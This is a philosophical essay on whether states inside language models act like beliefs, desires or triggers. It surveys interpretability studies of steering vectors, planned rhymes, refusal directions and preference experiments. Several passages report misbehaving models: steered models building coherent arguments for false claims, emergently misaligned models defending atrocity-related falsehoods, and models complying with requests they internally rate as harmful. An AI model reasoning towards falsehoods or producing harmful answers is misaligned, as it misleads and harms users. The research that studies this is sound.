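Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that models judge what is good and what is true along the same direction. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked it either to support or oppose each one or to rate its support from 0 to 9. They then applied principal component analysis to the activations for 134 of these statements, chosen to balance support and opposition, to find the direction of greatest variation. They chose layer 28, where the two answer formats gave the most similar directions. At that layer, the direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variance, and the coordinate along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's choice.

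Lu and colleagues then found the main direction for each of two other tasks. In one, the model classified 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. In the other, it judged 100 claims about the alphabet, such as that "a" comes before "b". The words' coordinates along the original direction correlated with their coordinates along the word-task direction at 0.964. For the alphabet claims, the corresponding correlation was 0.995. They call the shared direction the Valence-Assent Axis.

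These correlations make the directions look more alike than they are. The vectors themselves had correlations of only 0.556 and 0.640 with the original one. To see how both sets of figures can be right, suppose the activations for true and false claims are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The vectors (1, 0) and (0.64, 0.77) have a cosine of only 0.64, but the claims' coordinates are 1 and −1 along the first vector and 0.64 and −0.64 along the second, so the two sets of coordinates are perfectly correlated. Any vector that captures the main difference between the claims will put them in the same order. Still, unrelated vectors with several thousand components would have a correlation close to zero, so this much overlap needs explaining.

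Steering along the axis made the model more likely to support value statements and to call news headlines positive. When the model chose between two words with no real question to answer, steering changed its choice for pairs like "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect for pairs like "apple" and "banana".

Steering also changed the model's reasoning. When the researchers steered it towards the wrong answer and prompted it to reason first, its reasoning often supported that answer. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, its reasoning focused on their differences when steered towards "no" and on their shared classification when steered towards "yes". The researchers estimated that the strongest steering against the truth multiplied the odds of a coherent argument from false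 claims, relative to a sound argument, by about 11 for alphabetical order and 19 for general facts. They found similar effects on judgement and reasoning in all eight models they tested.

A false belief could have these effects on reasoning, but so could an instruction to argue for one side, like those given to barristers. The axis's direction of fit depends partly on what the axis represents, which could plausibly be any of three things.

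Lu and colleagues suggest in their abstract that a single state encodes both what is good and what is true. It is hard to say when such a state would be correct, because a true report of a massacre, for example, would have to count as partly right and partly wrong.

Another possibility is that the coordinate is a readiness to say yes. Every judgement task asked the model to approve or disapprove of something, and the researchers found the axis in activations just before the answer. They lean this way themselves when they say that it reflects "internal confidence rather than external correctness". Their evidence is how well the coordinate separated the alphabet claims by the model's own answers and by the truth, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

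| Model | By the model's answers | By the truth | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In the two smallest of these models, the coordinate matched the models' answers much more closely than the truth. A readiness to say yes would explain this, but so would a belief, since people with false beliefs tend to give false answers. The largest model's results are harder to explain by a mere readiness to say yes. It got 22 per cent of the claims wrong, yet its coordinate separated true claims from false ones almost perfectly and predicted its answers less well. In that model, the coordinate seems to represent whether a claim is true more than how the model will answer, though the evidence comes from a single simple task.

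On the remaining reading, goodness and truth have separate directions that overlap, and the method finds a blend of them. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found something similar for different kinds of goodness. They wrote 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently, and another 68 in which morality varied independently of the price of a background object. People's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05, but Qwen2.5 7B's correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Its ratings of economic value correlated much more strongly with morality (0.73) than with price (0.24).

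Cho and colleagues then reversed each activation's coordinate along the moral direction. The correlation between the model's economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. If a single state had represented every kind of goodness, reversing it should have made all the ratings worse. The improvement suggests that the network had separate information about price, which moral information was distorting. The distortion mostly went one way, since the model's moral ratings agreed closely with people's and grammar hardly affected them.

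This is also a fairly good example of an incorrect coordinate. Coordinates along the economic direction depended on the morality of the scene as well as on price, and the model's ratings were wrong in the same way. However, the intervention worked reliably only when it reversed the moral coordinate, not when it set it to zero. Cho and colleagues also found no confusion between morality and grammar in the closed models they tested, though they still found confusion between morality and price in several of them.

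Cho and colleagues didn't study truth, but their results make overlapping directions the most likely explanation of Lu and colleagues' axis, with a readiness to say yes perhaps adding to the overlap. In Lu and colleagues' judgement tasks, approving of a statement always went with the positive answer. A true statement about something bad, such as "Smallpox killed millions of people", followed by "Is this false?", could help to separate the explanations. A coordinate for truth should be high, one for readiness to say yes should be low, and one for goodness and truth together should be in between.

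### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can establish that a model has beliefs. Their main worry is that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, Michael Bratman's term for treating something as true for practical purposes, whether or not one believes it. A couple planning an outdoor wedding might accept that it will rain and hire a tent, even though they believe it probably won't. Acceptances can guide behaviour, fit together and occur in many domains, so they could meet much the same criteria as beliefs. The usual way to tell them apart is to watch people in different situations, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant, while acceptances vary with what is at stake.

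The worry matters for direction of fit because the couple have made no mistake if the day turns out dry. An acceptance is about how things are, but unlike a belief, it is not faulty if it doesn't match the world.

Friedman and Duede compare this with a problem in neuroscience that John Krakauer and colleagues described. Nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Researchers who studied electric fish, for example, had applied electrical signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly come from other fish and that prey produce much narrower ones. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on models should start from behaviour in varied conversations, using tests that a model would almost certainly fail without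 the ability in question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers some support for a behavioural approach. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs, used it to predict the model's responses to new prompts, and found that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs.

The argument is convincing against anyone who reads a coordinate in one setting and calls it a belief. But the difference between belief and acceptance suggests an experiment on the coordinate. The researcher could keep the clinic's stock list the same and tell the agent that a patient will travel two hours for the ibuprofen. If the agent becomes more cautious and the coordinate doesn't change, the coordinate is behaving like a belief. If the coordinate falls, it is behaving more like an acceptance. Friedman and Duede rightly say that designing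 suitable data for probes would be a research task in itself, but the task doesn't seem impossible.

Behaviour alone can also be misleading. After Sturgeon and colleagues gave some models a more thorough kind of character training, the models defended their characters' false beliefs 62 per cent of the time. Models with emergent misalignment defended false claims 56 per cent of the time. Emergent misalignment is a broad tendency towards harmful answers that can follow from training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice. On the truth scale, the characters' false beliefs had risen by only 0.12, while false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities had risen by 0.28 in the misaligned models. The comparison is rough because the two groups faced different claims, but similar behaviour seems to have accompanied rather different internal changes.

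Friedman and Duede accept that studying a model's internals can be useful, and questions about a particular direction require it. Two agents could write identical notices about ibuprofen while relying on different coordinates. Their behaviour might show that both take the cupboard to be full, but if it was empty, only changing the coordinates would show which one caused the mistake.

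## Tests for world-to-mind fit

A coordinate may be neither a desire nor an instruction even if raising it makes the clinic's agent order ibuprofen. A heartbeat makes blood carry oxygen around the body, but it would be strange to say that the heart tells the blood to do so. Ward, who takes this example from Price, calls a state a "trigger" if it reliably causes one behaviour without representing a goal. Another example is the firing of a motoneuron, a nerve cell that runs from the spinal cord to a muscle. The firing makes the muscle more likely to contract, but it isn't a command to contract.

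The philosopher William Ramsey had already made a similar point about descriptive states. The immune system responds reliably to infections without representing them.

### What a trigger lacks

Ward calls any state that shapes what a system does a directive state, and argues roughly as follows about which of them are representations:

1. It is only worth saying that a state represents something if this helps to explain what the system does.
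2. If a state can bring about an outcome through only one behaviour, its causes and effects already explain everything, and talk of representation adds nothing.
3. If a state can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours in different circumstances, saying that it represents the outcome helps to explain why the system keeps succeeding.
4. The state must also be specific to the outcome, so that fine changes in the state make fine changes in the outcome.
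5. Therefore, a directive state represents an outcome if and only if it contributes specifically to that outcome and can do so through different behaviours.

Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash they have. These actions have little in common except that each is a way to get the ingredient. A state in the brain's premotor cortex that causes grasping is a simpler example, since it can lead to different finger movements for slippery objects and awkwardly shaped ones. The state is still an example if it has always caused the same grasp, provided that it would cause a different one if its owner lost a finger.

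The fourth premise excludes states that contribute to almost everything. Some states of the cerebellum, for example, keep people balanced. People need balance to throw a ball, but those states don't represent throwing a ball.

Ward finds several conditions for directive content in Price's book, one of which is very similar to this one. Another requires the movements that a state causes to serve different functions on different occasions, as raising an arm can greet someone or block the sun. A bacterium can meet this condition however simple it is inside, because its tail sometimes moves it towards food and sometimes away from danger. But the condition excludes a navigation system that always takes an animal back to its birthplace, even one that makes the animal swim in water and fly in air. Both examples suggest that the number of functions matters less than what a single state can do in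 different circumstances.

Whether a state works through different behaviours depends on how finely one counts them. A motoneuron meets its muscle at many junctions, and a heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. If these variations count as different behaviours, the states that trigger the muscle and the heartbeat both count as representations. Ward sketches two replies. One is that the right way of counting depends on what researchers want to explain, but then the same state could be a representation in one study and not in another. The other is that two behaviours differ only if whatever uses the state treats them differently, but this may raise the same problem about the user.

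This problem is especially serious for language models, because two polite refusals with different wording are different outputs. One solution would be to count two behaviours as different only if each would succeed in some circumstances where the other would fail. Two refusals rarely differ in this way, but ordering from one supplier and ordering from another do. The rule isn't perfect, since a heart has to beat faster during exercise. However, nerves and hormones make most of this adjustment, so a single heartbeat doesn't have two ways of doing its job.

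Philosophers who follow David Lewis on signals raise another objection. They hold that a signal is an instruction if the receiver always acts on it in the same way, and a description if the receiver's action varies with the situation, which sounds like the opposite of Ward's view. Ward answers that they assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. A fixed response is not enough to make something a representation, since otherwise a heartbeat would count as an instruction to the blood.

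The two views are also compatible if the outcome stays fixed while the behaviour varies. This pattern would help distinguish desires from beliefs. The belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can lead to different outcomes, depending on whether the believer wants to stay dry, lend the umbrella to a friend or throw it away.

Ward admits that many motor commands neuroscientists call representations would not count as such on this account, but replies that scientists already use the word too freely. Shea would disagree, since he allows very simple states to have directive content. It therefore seems reasonable to treat a vector that meets Ward's conditions as a strong candidate for world-to-mind fit, without ruling out every vector that fails them. Ward's conditions are causal, and a functional account would also require the state to have the function of bringing about the outcome.

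### Four tests for a vector

Suppose that a coordinate in the clinic's agent might be a desire to have ibuprofen in stock. When a researcher raises it, the agent orders some from its usual supplier. Four further experiments would help to show whether the coordinate is more than a trigger:

- **New means.** The researcher blocks the supplier's website. The agent should try something else, such as another supplier or a message to the nurse.
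- **Stopping.** The researcher makes the first order fail, then lets a later one arrive. The push to get ibuprofen should last until the delivery and then stop.
- **Beliefs about means.** The researcher tells the agent that the usual supplier has closed. The agent should go straight to another one.
- **Specificity.** The researcher checks what else changes. The agent should get more ibuprofen, not more of everything, and a slightly different state should get something slightly different, such as another painkiller.

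The tests of new means and specificity come from Ward's conditions. The stopping test combines Smith's idea that a desire persists after the agent learns that it is unfulfilled with Dickie's requirement that the system detect success. Because Shea thinks Dickie's requirement is too strict, failing the stopping test should count for less than failing the others. The test of beliefs about means comes from Stalnaker's definition, which connects desire to belief.

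An agent could pass the test of new means without passing the test of beliefs. A fly trapped in a room may eventually find the open window by trying every direction, but telling it where the window is would not change how it searches.

In the stopping test, a researcher who holds a coordinate high can't see whether it would have fallen by itself. It would be better to raise it briefly, then read it at later tokens without intervening again. Holding it high can still be informative when the cupboard is already full of ibuprofen. If the coordinate's content is that the clinic should *have* ibuprofen, the agent has no reason to order more. If the agent keeps ordering, the content is probably closer to "order ibuprofen", or the coordinate is just a trigger.

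Specificity matters more in a language model than it might in a simpler system, because the rest of the network is so flexible. Suppose that raising the coordinate only makes ibuprofen a more prominent topic. The agent might then order it, recommend it to one patient and warn another against it. These different behaviours have no outcome in common except that ibuprofen gets mentioned.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports some of these results for a whole agent, GPT-OSS-20B navigating a grid. The agent did about equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid or swapped the start and the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. But when the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key 17 per cent of the time, and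 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The agent therefore found new means to its goal very reliably, but sometimes pursued means that were useless. The study didn't trace this behaviour to a single state, so it provides little evidence about whether any particular vector had world-to-mind fit.

### Planned rhymes

Some of the best evidence about a particular internal state comes from a model's poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

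The researchers traced this choice using features, which are components of a simplified copy of the network that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token after the first line, before the model began writing the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model was more likely to end the line with "habit", and the words before it changed to suit the new ending. They also injected a feature for "green" taken from another poem. When they tested steering at different positions, it changed the final word only at the newline.

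They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, one poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light":

| Injected word | Second line |
|---|---|
| None | Illuminating the peaceful night |
| Green | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| Rabbit | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. |

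These results come close to passing the test of new means. The same feature led to different lines in different poems, and each line prepared for the same word. A trigger for "rabbit" would probably produce the word without preparing for it. Neither of the new lines rhymes with "light", so the model wrote towards the injected word even though this broke the rhyme. But the researchers didn't block the model's usual route to the word, for instance by making it continue from an opening that suited "rabbit" badly.

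The features also do well on specificity, since changing the planned word usually changed the ending to match. The match isn't always exact. One line that the researchers present as a success ends with "hare", so the feature may represent the animal rather than the word.

There is less evidence about whether the push stops once its goal is met. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets, the feature tended to be active at the newline after the first line, when the rhyme was still to come, but not at the newline after the second. We would expect this if the push stopped once the couplet was complete, but a feature that only marked the end of a first line would behave the same way. A better test would be to make the second line fail to rhyme and check whether the feature becomes active again.

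None of these experiments tested beliefs about means. A researcher could test them by keeping the planned word fixed and telling the model that the second line must be a question, or that it may not contain a comparison. If the model still ended the line with "rabbit" while following the instruction, the feature would be combining with the model's information about what is allowed.

What looks like a planned word could instead be a forecast. The model may predict that the line will end in "rabbit" and then write "like a" because those words are likely in such a line. Injecting the feature would then give the model a false forecast, which it would make true. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could let the model begin its line and then replace the opening with words that make "rabbit" an unlikely ending. A forecast should change to fit the new opening, whereas a model with a plan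 should steer the line back to "rabbit". Existing results favour a plan over a trigger, but don't clearly favour it over a forecast.

It is also unclear how widespread such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and distinguished forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. A state involved only in forward planning would be much like a trigger. For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" might cause the last word without influencing "is".

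At the end of a couplet's first line, the researchers steered the models towards a rhyme from a different couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. To check for backward planning, the researchers took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word from each, and had the steered model finish them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets, so the words written under steering did little to prepare for the rhyme.

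The same models did plan backwards over shorter distances. Larger models chose "an" in preparation for "accountant" and sometimes wrote whole phrases, such as "in the night", to lead up to a word that the researchers had steered them towards. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct earlier words even when the model would have got them wrong. Models that train on their own outputs have to continue from their mistakes. This fits the earlier point that outcome training is a more likely source of directive functions than prediction alone.

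Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that looking only for readable plans can be misleading. In the largest models they tested from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, probes at the newline predicted the rhyme well. Replacing the newline activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B (95 per cent interval 48 to 78), but had almost no effect at any layer in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models relied instead on the activation at the last word of the first line. That activation could simply be a record of the word, which the model later uses to produce the rhyme.

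In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview, Williams also discusses planning as a feature of intention, and planned rhymes illustrate why his verdict on intention-like representations was mixed. A planned rhyme seems to guide what a model writes and to shape the steps towards a goal, but it concerns a single word and matters for only a line or so. A person, by contrast, can hold an intention to visit Paris for months and arrange other plans around the trip. In *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, Williams and several co-authors consider three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist must have, and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models.

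### Refusal and harmfulness

Safety training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a "refusal direction" that largely determines whether models refuse. It could do this in at least three ways: by representing the request as harmful, by representing not helping as the thing to do, or by merely triggering the usual words of refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence against the first explanation. They identified a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless request as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing how the model classified the request. Even without steering, models sometimes complied with requests that they internally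 classified as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation and describes a training method that links the two directions to make models safer.

The harmfulness direction behaves somewhat like the belief about the umbrella. Changing it changes what the model represents as true, and the model's behaviour changes as a result. The refusal direction comes later, closer to the behaviour, which makes it a better candidate for an instruction but also for a trigger, like a motoneuron, which is closer to movement than any intention is.

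An exchange under *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' online summary of their work, concerns an experiment in which they asked models whether a request could cause harm and told the models to answer either "No" or "Certainly". When the researchers steered towards refusal on harmless requests, the models generally still answered "No". A reader objected that a model that was really refusing would decline to answer the question. The researchers agreed that the direction may work in a shallower way, by directly eliciting words associated with refusal.

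If this is right, the refusal direction is much like a trigger. A state that represented not helping should also produce that result in other ways when the usual words aren't suitable, such as by changing the subject or giving a useless answer. But the experiment isn't a fair test of this, because the prompt offered only two answers and neither was a way of declining. The researchers expected mixed results if they removed that restriction. The evidence so far supports a separation between judging a request harmful and refusing it, but doesn't show whether the refusal direction has world-to-mind fit.

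### Preferences without effort

A model's choices can look like evidence of desire even if nothing else in its behaviour does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes were political policies or numbers of lives saved, either of people of different religions or nationalities or of different animal species. Each model's choices were so coherent that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted the others with an average accuracy of 94 per cent.

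The researchers then gave the models a chance to act on these preferences. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English, in what the prompt described as a competition. In an example from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the study, the model must write an essay on replacing street parking with bike lanes. If it wins, a sponsor will fund conservation work that should save 60 giant pandas. Three other language models, which did not see the promised outcome, judged which of two pieces was better.

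A desire should make a difference here. If a model wants the pandas to survive and learns that a good essay will help, it has a new reason to write well. The experiment therefore resembles the test of beliefs about means, except that it starts from a model's choices instead of a vector. Each of the 28 combinations of model and task counted as a success only if the result was reliably better than chance in the expected direction:

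| Comparison | First condition judged better | 95% interval | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 | 0 of 28 |
| Told to make a great effort or not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 | 25 of 28 |
| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 | – |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work, even though the models could clearly do better when told to. It didn't help when a model ranked the two outcomes further apart, or when the models could reason before writing essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a prompt that mentioned no outcome. Harmful outcomes did make the work worse, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals.

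The simplest explanation is that the choices expressed either judgements about which outcome is better or a habit of answering such questions in a certain way, and that neither motivates the models to work harder. Carruthers's view of pleasure suggests that a state can represent something as good without being an instruction to bring it about. But preferences may affect only some behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

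A reader of the blog post objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. If so, they might have the desire but not act on it, because a desire gives no reason to act without a belief that acting will help. Someone who would do a great deal to save pandas still won't write a better essay for a sponsor they think is imaginary. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* replies that harmful outcomes did affect behaviour in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning showed signs of belief in the scenario much more often than signs of suspicion.

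The results on harmful outcomes show that models responded to the promised outcome, but not that they believed the project was real, since safety training could make them hold back from a harmful project either way. People may likewise be reluctant to help plan a murder in a game. The models' written reasoning is better evidence, although the main experiments had reasoning turned off and a model might not write down its doubts.

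Researchers could address the objection by looking inside the models, as the reader suggested. They could use a truth direction that had passed the tests for mind-to-world fit to estimate whether a model believed in the sponsor, then see whether preferred outcomes improved its work when it did. If preferred outcomes still made no difference, it would be hard to argue that the preferences were desires for those outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available. A preference between outcomes in the world may also work differently from the preferences between tasks that Gilg and colleagues trained their probe to predict.

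## Whether one state can have both fits

According to besire theories, the woman's judgement that helping the stranger is right and her motivation to help are a single state. J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" in 1986. Philosophers use besires to explain how a moral judgement can be true or false, like a belief, and also move people to act, like a desire (Edwards 2011, *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*). Their opponents usually follow David Hume in holding that a belief never moves anyone to act without a separate desire.

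### The charge of incoherence

Michael Smith thinks besires are "just plain incoherent". His argument starts from his dispositional account of fit:

1. A besire that p would be a single state with the fit of a belief that p and the fit of a desire that p.
2. A state with the fit of a belief that p tends to vanish when its owner has a perception that not-p.
3. A state with the fit of a desire that p tends to persist through the same perception, and disposes its owner to bring it about that p.
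4. No single state can tend both to vanish and to persist in the same circumstances.
5. Therefore, there are no besires.

For example, a besire that there is beer in the fridge would tend both to disappear and to persist when the person who had it found no beer there.

Edwards answers that one thing can have opposing tendencies. A football team, for example, tends both to score points and to stop points from being scored. But a team scores at one end of the field and defends the other, so it can do both, whereas Smith's besire would have to both disappear and persist.

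The main reply to Smith rejects the first premise instead. Margaret Little argued in 1997 that a besire has the fit of belief towards one content and the fit of desire towards another. Park (2013) rejects besires in *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment*, but explains why this is the better version of the theory. If both fits concerned the same content, someone with a besire that it is right to save a drowning child would want it to *be* right, as though it weren't already right and they had to make it so. But people in that situation want to save the child.

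The contradiction disappears if the state has two contents. The woman's state has mind-to-world fit towards "helping is right" and world-to-mind fit towards "I help". If she learns that the fall was part of a street performance, she stops thinking that she ought to help and loses the urge to. If she notices only that nobody has helped yet, she has no reason to change her judgement, and she still feels moved to help. Neither discovery requires her state both to vanish and to persist. Park agrees that Smith's argument fails here, because evidence against a belief normally removes both the belief and the desire to act on it.

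In *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Law (2007) argues that even a single content can have both fits if fit is a matter of norms. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage it. You ought to give up the belief because the evidence is against it, and you ought to keep it because of the money. These are different kinds of "ought", so they don't contradict each other. Law concludes that one state could be subject to both the norms for beliefs and the norms for desires.

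This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence on a normative account, but the pixie belief isn't itself a besire. A desire for pixies on the wall would call for putting them there, and the money only gives you a reason to have the belief.

Hope is a more familiar candidate. *A State of Besire* (2021) describes Brown, who hopes for a raise. When his boss tells him that he won't get one, he will probably stop believing that he will get it, but he may go on hoping until he sees his next pay cheque. Hope therefore survives strong contrary evidence, as a desire does, but gives way when the evidence is conclusive, as a belief does. Hope also doesn't seem to be just a belief plus a desire. Vera and Alex, for example, each get a lottery ticket for their birthday. Both would like to win and think it unlikely, but only Alex hopes to win and keeps thinking about what to buy.

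Stubborn beliefs also pass this test. Fred's belief that it won't rain survives the black clouds, though presumably not a downpour, but nobody would call it a besire. Evidence also bears differently on hope and belief. A novelist who has sold 20 copies has no grounds for hoping to win the Nobel Prize, and we can criticise the hope for that. But if it rains, someone who reasonably hoped for good weather is only disappointed, whereas someone who believed the weather would be good was wrong.

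### When the judgement stays and the motive goes

The different-contents reply shows only that besires are possible. David McNaughton argued in *Moral Vision* (1988) that people aware of a moral requirement are aware both that the world is a certain way and that they must change it. Margaret Little used besires to defend the idea that virtue is a kind of knowledge. On views like these, someone who fully appreciates that a stranger needs help is already moved to help.

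People who are depressed or exhausted may judge that helping is right but feel no inclination to do it. Philosophers call this kind of listlessness accidie. Weak-willed people know that they ought to help but do something else. If the judgement can remain when the motive has gone, the two seem to be separate states.

Weakness of will is the less convincing example. An official who takes a bribe while believing that it is wrong may still have some motivation to refuse, which the desire for money outweighs. Nick Zangwill imagines a sharper case, in which two rational officials are equally sure that taking bribes is wrong, but one refuses and the other accepts. He explains this by a difference in their desires. Park replies on behalf of besire theorists that a besire could vary both in how confident its owner is and in how strongly it moves them. Similarly, a single sound can vary independently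 in pitch and loudness.

Listlessness is harder to explain in this way. A listless person's judgement seems to survive without any motivation, whereas a sound can't exist without any loudness. According to Park, Sergio Tenenbaum answers that listless people haven't fully grasped what they claim to believe, or don't have the same kind of moral belief as people who act on it. Park asks what they have instead, since they sincerely call it a belief and are in a better position than Tenenbaum to know. Someone who lies in bed feeling guilty about not visiting a friend seems to understand fully that they ought to go.

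Jonathan Dancy has a more promising answer. He distinguishes states that can motivate by themselves from states that can't exist without motivating. A moral belief might move someone without the help of a separate desire, yet fail to move the same person when they are depressed. But Dancy thinks that people are motivated by belief, and that desire is just the condition of being moved. His theory is therefore a better defence of the idea that beliefs can motivate than of the idea that one state has both fits.

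Park's own argument against besires uses a different kind of change. Suppose you are thirsty and want to open the fridge because you believe there is water in it. Before you get there, you find a bottle on the table and drink it. You still believe there is water in the fridge, but you no longer want to open it. Since one state can't both persist and expire, Park concludes that the belief and the desire are distinct. That is right in this case, but besire theorists can accept it because their claim is about moral judgements. They therefore have more reason to worry about the listless person.

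Listlessness shows that someone can judge an action right without being moved to do it. It doesn't follow that everyone who is moved has two separate states, one for the judgment and one for the motivation. Similarly, some cameras can't make calls, but someone who can take pictures and make calls may have only one device, a phone with a camera.

A change within one person is better evidence. Suppose the woman who helped the stranger becomes depressed. She still judges that helping is right, for the same reasons and with the same confidence, but is no longer moved to help. The simplest explanation is that one of her states continued and another stopped. A besire theorist can say that her besire ended and an ordinary belief took its place. Nothing rules this out, but the new belief would have to match the besire in everything except its power to move her, which makes the theory look rather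 contrived.

Simon Blackburn has a different objection, that besires would make some moral criticism impossible. In the example Edwards discusses, boys at a boarding school tease a shy newcomer. We want to say that the boys saw his shyness correctly but reacted badly. If seeing and reacting were a single state, we could say only that they lacked the state kinder boys have. Edwards replies that a teacher could still ask the boys what they noticed about him and then criticise their attitude to it. This reply works if a single state can go wrong in two separate ways, as some very simple animal signals appear to.

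### The hen's call

When a hen finds food, she makes a particular call, and her chicks come and eat. Millikan argues that the call both reports food and summons the chicks. It is false if there is no food, and unsatisfied if the chicks ignore it. Millikan named such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end.

Millikan denies that the call simply combines a description with an instruction, because of how the chicks use it. A chick presumably doesn't form a belief that there is food over there, recall that it wants to eat, and work out that it should go. The call leads directly to movement, so the chick goes wherever the hen finds food. To use a pure description or a pure goal, an animal must be able to combine facts with goals, which takes some ability to reason. Millikan thinks that double-sided representations came first, and that beliefs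 and desires developed from them.

Sinclair (2012), in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, uses the hen to answer the common objection that either half of a besire can always exist without the other. The hen and her chicks cannot separate the description from the instruction while their minds stay as they are, and our being able to imagine an animal with only one of the two doesn't show otherwise. The call's description and instruction also have different contents, so Smith's argument doesn't apply to it either.

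Millikan also suggests that human intentions have both directions of fit, but with a single content. If you intend to go to Paris on Friday, the intention leads you to buy a ticket. It also lets you turn down a dinner invitation for that evening, because you can treat the trip as a fact about your future. Millikan argues that it would be wasteful for the brain to store the same information twice, once as a plan and once as a prediction.

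Smith's argument doesn't seem to rule out this example, even though the plan and the prediction are both that you will be in Paris on Friday. If you notice on Wednesday that you are still at home, you can keep both, because you haven't perceived that you won't be in Paris on Friday. If all the trains are cancelled and there is no other way to get there, you will probably give up both. Millikan's appeal to waste is the weaker part of her case, since brains might well store some things twice. Forming an intention might also cause a separate belief that you will carry it out.

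### Whether every representation is double

Artiga's objection to Millikan, that her theory gives directive content even to ordinary beliefs, is part of a larger argument. Artiga sets it out in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, roughly as follows:

1. A representation always stands between a producer and a consumer, both of which have functions.
2. Some condition in the world always helps to explain how the consumer performs its function. On Millikan's theory, the representation says that this condition holds.
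3. The representation is always supposed to make the consumer produce some effect, or one of a set of effects. On Millikan's theory, the representation tells the consumer to produce it.
4. Therefore, every representation must have both descriptive and directive content.

If this is right, there could be no pure beliefs or pure desires. That would be particularly awkward for Millikan, whose view was attractive partly because it seemed able to explain how pure instructions developed from double-sided signals.

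Artiga argues against the obvious reply that only signals with a fixed response are instructions. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn each other of danger. If some beavers responded by hiding and others by running away, attacking or guarding the burrow, the slap would no longer seem to instruct them to do anything in particular. It would seem to mean only that a predator is nearby. But on Millikan's theory, it would mean this because a predator's presence made all those responses useful. Artiga concludes that the theory still requires a set of responses that the slap is supposed to produce, and that this set gives the slap directive content, however vague.

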